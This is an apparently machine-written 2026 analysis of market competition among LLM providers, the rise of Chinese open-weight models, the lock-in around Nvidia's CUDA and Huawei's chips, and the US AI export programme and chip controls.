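*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, focusing on the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped immediately after its release and settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its customers mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Gemini models had no obvious effect on the use of competing models, so they probably attracted new work. Because this is a simple before-and-after comparison, it is better evidence of how fast developers adopted the models than of where the demand came from.

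Fradkin also found multi-homing in four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. Each app's users relied on a mix of models. This does not prove that individuals use several models, since the same mix would appear if each person used only one but different people preferred different ones.

Even though switching was easy, some users chose models that were neither the cheapest nor the highest-scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and scored lower on a well-known programming test when its reasoning mode was off. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the tests didn't measure, a better brand, or closer integration with coding tools.

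### How fast a model loses its value

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses archived copies of OpenRouter's pages to follow 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. A version is a fixed set of trained parameters that does not wear out, so if it loses value, the main reason must be that buyers have better alternatives.

The researchers measured each model version's share of OpenRouter's revenue, starting in its fourth week to give developers time to adopt it. They called a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable 10 percent of those on sale when it was released. The typical frontier version lost half of its share in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96 percent in a year. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale by then earned about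 as much as before.

Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third. This split depends on how the researchers define a frontier version and on their assumption that older versions' appeal stays constant. Under some alternative choices, the rivals' portion falls to between half and two thirds. Fradkin's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compatible with this, because customers may move to the same company's next version at first, but rivals release dozens of comparable versions over a leading version's life.

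Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the speed of the decline:

weekly loss = θ × (1 − s) × g / 52

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's market share, and g is how much the capability of the models in use grows in a year. In programming, θ is 3.03, g is 1.04 and s is about 0.03, so the formula predicts a loss of about 6 percent a week, compared with an actual loss of about 8 percent. Across 12 kinds of use, the predictions were close to the actual rates on average.

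In Arthur's model, the number of past users causes lock-in. The formula succeeds without a term for that number, which is fairly good evidence that network effects do little to protect a model version on this marketplace. If other models stopped improving, a version would keep its share however old it was.

How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the use. Its share halves in about nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 29 weeks in role-play. In translation, its share did not fall during the first year, although the formula predicts a loss of about 3 percent a week.

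Zhang and colleagues examined 277 apps and found that versions lost share because each app replaced old models with new ones, not because the apps using them lost business to other apps. A new frontier version typically became one of an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace.

A developer can keep its customers by releasing better versions, even though customers leave each version over time. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a developer ahead of its main competitors, the extra revenue it gained did not measurably decline within a year. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. In July 2026, 81 percent of its tokens went to models that had not been on the service six months earlier, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Yet Anthropic has received more than 60 percent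 of spending in every month that Vercel has measured.

### Why OpenRouter's buyers are unusual

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers who pay as they go and chose the service so they could switch between models. The largest run coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week, so a slightly better or cheaper model quickly repays the cost of testing it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a new release.

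The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly. They also leave out consumer products such as ChatGPT. When OpenAI makes a new model the default in ChatGPT, use of the old model collapses even though customers have not switched to another company.

In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed people about which AI assistants they had actively used in the past six months (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent had used at least two and 52.9 percent at least three. In the wider sample of 237, two thirds had used ChatGPT, nearly half Gemini, about a quarter Claude, and about a quarter DeepSeek.

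Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but their survey doesn't establish this. They recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80 percent of respondents used AI daily. People who try several assistants for fun are probably common in such a group and rarer among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The survey also makes no distinction between people who tried a second assistant once or twice in six months and people who divide their work between two.

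### Evidence that customers stay

The same survey suggests that some users become attached to their first AI tool. People who started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain the gap, but people who had already left one product may be harder to please.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) lists what customers would lose or have to rebuild if they switched models. An individual loses stored conversations and the personalisation that depends on them. A company has to reconnect its software, grant new permissions, and adjust the prompts and tests it wrote for the old model. Banks, hospitals and public agencies also need a supplier that will accept legal liability and document how it handles their data. Downloading an open model's parameters doesn't provide this, so these customers may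 stay with an expensive supplier even if the open model works equally well.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a model version after a median of 16 months. A company therefore has to repeat part of its testing every year or two, whether it moves to its supplier's next version or to a competitor's model. The supplier's next version will usually be easier to approve, because the contract and permissions are already in place.

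The best recent figures on business customers come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American companies. In October 2025, 35.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). The Decoder reported that Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, by 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent. In July, Anthropic had 43.5 percent and OpenAI 39.7 percent, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Both companies' figures rose so much between April and July that Ramp may have changed its sample or method, so the order is more reliable than the exact levels. The figures measure the share of businesses that pay each company, not how much they spend.

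Anthropic went from a distant second to first in about six months, which would be surprising in a market with strong lock-in. But OpenAI's share was also higher in July than in the previous October, so many businesses seem to have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that 16 percent of businesses paid for both, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different tools, or that companies may be trying a second supplier before choosing one. In the second case, paying for both would be temporary.

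### The rise of Chinese open-weight models

The other challenge to the leaders comes from China. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, counts more than 113,000 models that others have built from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

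*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, applies the ecosystem argument to China, arguing that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which leads to further adoption. Derivatives, which are models adapted from a base model, make switching harder because a developer who wants a different base model has to repeat the adaptation. But Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop updating their models soon lose ground. A large number of derivatives is therefore weak evidence of which model people will build on next.

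The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters. K3 beat the best American models in blind tests of website programming, and Sacks called the result "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. K3 ranked third on a broader index of capability.

K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it used more tokens than most models to reach an answer, which reduced its price advantage. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on K3, $3,443 on Sol and $5,631 on Fable 5. K3 was also less than half as fast as either.

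Taboga compares how financial markets reacted to K3 and to R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 1.5 percent both times, but different companies suffered the largest losses:

| Company | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
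| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not available | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's claim to have trained its models very cheaply led investors to expect lower demand for chips. K3 mostly hurt the share prices of other Chinese developers that sell little besides models. Alibaba, which also has shops, a cloud service and a large customer base, lost hardly anything. Taboga concludes that such complements protect a company when models become interchangeable. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, because company earnings, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected share prices over the same few days in July.

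Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Nolan reports that the company later opened talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds in return for up to 30 percent of the revenue. An agreement would give Moonshot access to computing capacity and to customers who already trust those suppliers.

Some businesses have already moved work to Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to review documents, which it had previously done with Claude. Harvey, a legal software company that used to customise American models, built its new model on K3. Taboga cites a report that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. These examples show that demanding customers can switch, but there are too few to establish how common switching is.

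### The dispute over open weights

Eight days after K3's release, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), a Chinese essay on the future of the Chinese and American AI industries, points out that the signatories' business interests match their position. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell computing power, so they gain when more people run models. Meta gains if models become a cheap complement to its apps and advertising, and application companies want to be able to switch models.

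Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, did not sign. It has stressed the biological and cybersecurity risks of powerful models and wants mandatory tests. Those risks are real despite its commercial interest, since nobody can recall a model's parameters after publication. The dispute matters for competition because a ban on Chinese open models would remove the cheapest alternatives from the American market. The leading companies would then hold their position partly because of regulation rather than customer loyalty.

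### Downloads, tokens and dollars

Huxiu notes that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face but less than 4 percent of spending on Vercel. These figures measure different things on different websites, and the spending figure soon went out of date. It comes from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), which covers June. That month, the four Chinese developers that Vercel counts (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) processed 29 percent of its tokens for just under 4 percent of spending, so their tokens cost about a tenth as much as other developers' tokens.

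A month later the four had 36 percent of tokens and 8.6 percent of spending. Nearly all of the increase in spending went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models could do work that customers had previously given to expensive American models. Asplund writes in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models passed 50 percent of usage on OpenRouter in 2026.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
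|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, year to March 2026 | Chinese models: 41% | Whether anyone used the model. Automated downloads also inflate the count |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 (Asplund) | Chinese open models: over 50% | Large enterprise contracts and companies' own chatbots |
| Tokens on Vercel, July 2026 | Four Chinese developers: 36% | Qwen, and any model that a company runs on its own machines |
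| Spending on Vercel, July 2026 | The same four: 8.6% | The same models, and any discounts from list prices |
| American businesses on Ramp, July 2026 (Nolan) | 6.1% of those buying AI paid for a platform that offers open and Chinese models | Which models they used on it |

China was ahead on OpenRouter in mid-2026 by number of tokens, the measure Krishnan prefers. American companies were far ahead on Vercel by spending. Downloads indicate what developers are experimenting with, and spending, which companies can pay to develop the next model. Neither includes the value a company gets from running a free model on its own computers.

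Ramp's figures suggest that businesses mostly use Chinese models in addition to American ones. Among businesses that used platforms offering open and Chinese models in June 2026, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI.

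Figures from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imply that 16 to 24 percent of the start-ups that pitched to the firm used Chinese models. Casado said that 80 percent of those using open models used Chinese ones. ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports his later clarification that 20 to 30 percent of applicants used open models. The 80 percent figure is often repeated as a share of all AI start-ups, as in Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*.

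According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2025, 62 percent in a week of January 2026 and 23 percent in a week of July 2026. Most of the fall therefore happened within about six months. The number of tokens these models processed still nearly tripled in that time, because total use of OpenRouter grew so fast. Taboga also cites a study which found that closed models processed roughly 80 percent of the tokens between May and September 2025, but that figure includes closed models from all companies, so it is not directly comparable with the 23 percent.

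### Has a dominant design emerged?

Developers have largely settled on one basic design for language models. Nearly all leading models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers still change the size, the training and many components, as disk-drive makers did after settling on an architecture. Models also accept and return text in such similar ways that OpenRouter can offer hundreds of them through one connection. This similarity helps challengers, because a customer can switch models without redesigning its product.

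The software that runs models as agents, often called a harness, is less settled. It prepares the model's instructions, selects the information to include, calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions in the model's output and handles errors. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come from companies that make models, while Cursor supports open and closed models from several developers. Some coding agents run in a command window, others in a code editor or in the cloud.

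Huxiu argues that lasting lock-in is more likely to come from the harness and applications than from the model, because the harness and applications hold a company's data, permissions and working procedures. The OpenRouter studies are consistent with this, since apps stay in use while the models inside them change. However, the studies do not measure how hard it would be for a company to replace an app.

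The strongest candidate for a standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. The owner of a database sets up one MCP server, which lists the operations a model may request. Any assistant that supports MCP can read the list and request an operation, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 tools could take 500 connectors without a common protocol, but a shared protocol reduces that to 60, with one for each assistant and one for each tool.

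OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and at the end of that year Anthropic gave it to a foundation that no single company controls. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis lists an MCP connector for its economic data on the page of its FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). MCP connections can work with a rival's product, so they give Anthropic little power to keep customers. Some switching costs remain, because a company that changes assistants still has to set up credentials and access rules again. MCP also doesn't cover everything that agents need. For example, Google introduced a separate protocol in 2025 for agents to communicate with each other.

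### Early and late signs

The architecture of models, the protocol for connecting them to tools, and the concentration of spending all look typical of a late stage of development. The four largest American developers still received 89 percent of spending on Vercel in July 2026, down from at least 93 percent in each of the previous seven months. A new competitor needs a great deal of money and computing power, even though customers could try its model in minutes.

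Turnover among models and the entry of new suppliers suggest that AI development is still at an early stage. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1 percent in April 2026 to a quarter in July. Prices also suggest this, because products still differ enough for expensive ones to survive. The average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other developers. Agent software seems to be at an early stage too, and may offer the best remaining chance to win an ecosystem advantage in the upper layers of the stack.

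Fast growth has helped challengers, but it may be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by businesses on Ramp rose only 1.65 percent in October 2026. One month is weak evidence, but if growth stays slow, challengers will have to win more of their business from companies that already have an approved supplier. OpenRouter's data are least informative about those companies.

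## Do chip sales and export packages tie other countries to one supplier?

Companies usually find it harder to switch chips than to switch models, because a program compiled for Nvidia's chips will not run on another company's. Sacks and other officials hope this will keep foreign buyers of American chips using American technology.

### How CUDA keeps customers

Developers use CUDA to write kernels, the programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Each kernel runs an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, across thousands of small processors working together. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, use different instructions and file formats, as AMD explains on its website, so a company that switches has to translate and recompile its kernels.

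Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls ready-made kernels for them. It is therefore hard to switch to another chip mainly because of what Nvidia has built around CUDA over nearly two decades. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* mentions CUDA's large libraries of pre-written code, its supporting tools, Nvidia's own networking equipment and engineers' expertise in using them. A rival chip has to be good enough to make up for losing these.

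Much of the cost of switching chip suppliers is fixed, so it matters less to large buyers. Suppose that converting a company's software costs $5 million and that a rival's chips do the same work for 10 percent less. A company that spends $20 million a year on chips would recover the cost in two and a half years, while one that spends $2 billion would recover it in about nine days. But if the converted software runs 11 percent slower, the company has to buy enough extra chips to cancel the savings.

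### Large buyers that use other chips

Several of the largest buyers have reduced their dependence on Nvidia. Google DeepMind used Nvidia's chips for its early breakthroughs but now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic also began with Nvidia, but by September 2025 it was designing its training mainly for Amazon's Trainium chips, while also using TPUs and Nvidia's chips. An article in Just Security concludes that Chinese laboratories, which have political reasons to leave Nvidia, can probably do the same.

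These companies had unusual advantages. Google designs its own chips, and both Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. AMD has also had to pay heavily for customers. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes the shares AMD offered OpenAI as a discount of up to 105 percent, which at the upper end is more than the full price of the chips. A foreign bank or ministry that wants a few thousand chips would not get such terms. Shan, Nishball and Xie once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but raised their estimate six months later.

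### Does AI make it cheaper to leave?

In 2026 engineers used AI agents to rewrite very large programs much faster than before. Jarred Sumner wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies benefit from publicity about what coding agents can do.

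Both projects moved software between programming languages, and the new version could run on the same processors as the old. Moving a program off CUDA is harder because its kernels have to run fast on a chip with a different design. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, while AMD's large AI chips use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may produce correct results on an AMD chip but use the chip inefficiently.

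In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), engineers at Meta describe how they move CUDA code to AMD chips. AMD's tools first translate the code, then an AI agent compiles it and fixes errors until the program builds. If AMD has no equivalent of a specialised Nvidia library, the agent can write a substitute. The engineers conclude that agents have "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching", but that getting equally good performance on both chips is still a challenge. Meta now trains models at production scale on AMD's MI350X chip. It buys enormous numbers of chips and gains from competition between suppliers, but its account is first-hand evidence from a company that has made the move.

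Some programs are easier than others to move to another supplier's chips. *Octopus*, which simulates how electrons behave, needed few changes to run on AMD's chips, because most of AMD's functions closely match Nvidia's (*Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026)). A library for particle physics data was harder to move. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026) reports that directly translated kernels can run five to ten times slower when the data are irregular, but that the developers closed the gap with a small set of reusable techniques.

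*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could move ten machine-learning research projects from Nvidia's chips to Google's. After the move, a full run took a median of 0.62 times as long as before, with a range of 0.33 to 2.58. Five projects ran faster and four ran slower. These figures reflect the speed of the chips as well as the quality of the conversion. In one project, which shrinks language models by removing parts of them, the converted program chose a smaller model and its results fell below the baseline. The original code also often failed to reproduce its own published results on Nvidia's chips, and these gaps were larger than the changes caused by conversion. Poor results after a switch may therefore come from the old software rather than the new chip.

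Agents have more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips because there is much less published code for them to learn from. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) asked AI agents to write 53 basic operations for Ascend and ran 20 tests on each. An agent built for CUDA passed 156 of the 1,060 tests and completed none of the operations. Another agent, KOPE, which stores and reuses what it learns about the target chip, passed 897 with the same underlying model. This suggests that agents can partly make up for a shortage of examples by experimenting, though the experiment did not test translating existing CUDA code.

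AI is therefore lowering the cost of leaving Nvidia, though how much depends heavily on the program and the new chip. If it cut the cost of the conversion in the earlier example from $5 million to $500,000, the company that spends $20 million a year would recover that cost in three months. Smaller buyers could then afford conversions that only giants like Google and Meta can easily afford today. Cheaper conversion would also make it easier for Huawei's customers to leave.

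A second threat to CUDA is the shift from training models to inference, or running finished models for users. A company that runs one model all day has fewer kernels to convert than a laboratory that tries new ideas every week. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* describes inference and coding agents as the first credible threats to CUDA, but adds that they may give Nvidia its next advantage.

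### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei has taken most of the market share that Nvidia lost in China. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia would have about 8 percent and Huawei 50 percent in 2026 (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

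Chinese AI chips have improved faster than some experts expected. In 2025 Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, predicted that China would not match Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip before late 2027 (ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*). By June 2026 analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable, by some measures, to the H200, a later and better Nvidia chip. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

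Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them into machines it calls supernodes. It said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 of an earlier version (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). It also plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips. DeepSeek intends to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

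The software has improved too. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, says software was the main obstacle to using Ascend, but that this has changed in the past 18 months as new kinds of model made developers less dependent on CUDA's special features. DeepSeek has released tools that help other developers use Ascend. HiSilicon has an interest in giving this account. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies have so far replaced Nvidia more in inference than in training.

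Huawei's most serious problem is supply. It recently raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 60 percent, blaming a shortage of components. American controls prevent it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines or the latest memory from South Korea, although it now designs some memory itself. McGuire calculated that Nvidia might make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027, each with 26 times the performance of Huawei's best, so Huawei would need to make about 200 million to match Nvidia's total performance. Huawei has since improved its plans, so the exact figure is out of date, but it still cannot meet demand even in China.

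### The 5G analogy

American officials often justify chip exports by pointing to Huawei's success in 5G. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said other countries did not buy Western equipment because the United States could not "create the environment and the packages necessary to export it out" (quoted in AI Frontiers). In this view, Huawei won because it offered a complete system on good terms, and the United States should now do the same with AI.

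The analogy makes claims about both how Huawei won its contracts and how it kept them. Kratsios's remark is about winning them, and here the comparison is reasonable, since governments with little technical experience may well prefer a complete system. It is less convincing about why customers stay, because Nvidia's chips, unlike Huawei's 5G equipment, let their owner run any company's model. Just Security compares AI chips to generators, whose maker has no control over what the owner powers with them, whereas an electricity company keeps control of supply and price.

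China's own AI industry is the best evidence for this objection. Chinese developers used American hardware to train all but three of the models that AI Frontiers counted for 2024, so they were building the main competitors to American models with American chips. That count is two years old, but leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia's chips in September 2026, which suggests that the pattern has not disappeared.

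Dean Ball, the main drafter of the executive order that created the American export programme, has acknowledged that the United States might help pay for data centres abroad and then find them running Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers build and run services in other countries together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, as OpenAI does through OpenAI for Countries. This would give the supplier a continuing role, which selling chips alone does not.

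| What a foreign customer gets | What ties the customer to the supplier afterwards |
|---|---|
| Huawei 5G equipment | The hardware needs Huawei's software, so leaving means replacing the equipment |
| Nvidia chips in the customer's own data centre | CUDA code, staff skills and orders for newer chips, but not the choice of model |
| Rented chips in an American company's cloud | The supplier can check who uses the chips and can end the service |
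| A closed American model | The supplier controls access, price and updates |
| A Chinese open-weight model | Very little, apart from the customer's own adaptations |

### The American export programme

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

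The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had to form a group, or consortium, that could supply all five layers of a "full-stack" package:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for particular fields, such as healthcare or farming

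An American company must lead each consortium. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, although the Commerce Department can make exceptions. Chinese companies cannot be members, and the packages cannot include their open-weight models. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only for its own country.

Applicants did not need to name a buyer, and a buyer does not have to take all five layers. A government could take only the chips and run Chinese models on them, which makes the programme less effective at locking buyers in.

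Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, because another executive order had required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Some companies lead several consortia, so the 33 consortia have only 19 different leaders, including Microsoft and IBM (IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026)).

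Commerce Department trade officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers from what they call a menu. The selected groups also get introductions to foreign governments, faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*. Selection does not come with a contract or guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer, so the list of 33 consortia is not yet evidence that the programme has increased exports.

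### The criticism and the officials' case

The policy analysts Winter-Levy and Tawil agree with the programme's aim but not its design. In Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, which appeared before Commerce made its selection, they warn that most of the sales credited to the programme may be ones American companies would have made anyway. The first project officials presented as part of the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established. Winter-Levy and Tawil would concentrate on large countries that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese technology. They criticise Commerce for naming no priority markets and for explaining its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words.

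They also think that an official American label could put buyers off. France's decision to keep its national health data on Microsoft's cloud led to years of controversy over whether the American government could access it, and France eventually moved to a domestic supplier. Supporters of an export package like that it ties buyers to the United States, but governments with similar worries may refuse it for that reason.

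Officials argue that American companies need help against competitors with strong state support. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official responsible for international trade, said that the programme would help ensure that global AI infrastructure rests on "American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration). The call for proposals partly addresses the complaint about unnecessary support by favouring proposals for markets where American involvement could affect whether a buyer chooses American technology or a rival's from China or another "country of concern". Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, supplying only the layers that the customer wants. This is close to the approach that Winter-Levy and Tawil preferred, although much depends on which deals Commerce supports.

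Some of the difficulty would remain however the export packages were designed. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that deals that need government help often have the weakest business case, and that countries where China is a real competitor usually want to buy from both sides.

### What China exports

China's exports are strongest in models, the layer where the supplier keeps the least control. A foreign company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, as many Western companies do, and it keeps its copy even if the developer stops updating the model. This makes the models attractive to customers who fear dependence, but it gives China little power over those customers. Free models can still weaken an American advantage by giving the owners of American chips an alternative to American models.

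Chinese chips have spread much less. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell the whole Chinese stack abroad, and has looked at markets including Malaysia and Egypt. But Xu said in September that Huawei supplied only a limited number of foreign customers and had no plans to expand abroad yet, because Chinese buyers came first. Huawei's cloud division, however, scheduled the global launch of a service that rents out Ascend 950 chips for 30 November (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). Renting would let Huawei reach foreign customers with fewer chips, since several customers can share the same machines.

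Sacks warned in 2025 that China was exporting "Huawei chips + DeepSeek models" to poorer countries. China was already exporting the models then, but not yet the chips.

### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

American policy on selling chips to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In August it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved the much stronger H200. Lawfare attributes such changes to the billions of dollars in sales that the controls take from the companies the United States depends on for its technological lead.

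Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls gave the Chinese market to Huawei. Events after December 2025 support part of this argument. Chinese officials, alarmed by the H20 restrictions, were already pushing companies towards domestic chips while Nvidia waited for permission to sell the H200. When permission came, few customers returned. Nvidia reported in 2026 that its first H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. Xu accepts that Chinese chips are less powerful than foreign ones but stresses that their supply is guaranteed, and American restrictions made that guarantee much more valuable.

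Opponents of chip sales reply that China would have replaced Nvidia anyway. Beijing has a well-funded plan to make its own chips, and it has discouraged the use of American ones through energy-efficiency rules and security warnings. McGuire says that in 2019, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products, Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world. Selling more chips would therefore give Chinese laboratories more computing power without stopping Huawei. American laboratories have also been short of chips, so extra sales to China could leave them with fewer.

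Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different restrictions. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise. A ban on making advanced chips for Huawei, or on supplying the machines and memory it needs, limits how many customers it can serve. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced Huawei's 2019 design. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no new AI chips until 2024, by McGuire's account. The sales restrictions probably sped up a switch to Chinese chips that Beijing already wanted, while the manufacturing restrictions delayed it.

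Nvidia's collapse in China is also weak evidence that CUDA has stopped mattering there, because both governments helped cause it. Continued smuggling suggests that some developers would still choose Nvidia if they could. The collapse is better evidence that software lock-in does not protect a supplier when either government decides to end the relationship.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba have done this on a large scale in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The United States restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

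Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence or may lose access to future chips. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

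The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft could fill a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company could. This favours renting out chips over selling them, and renting gives American companies more control over how customers use the chips.

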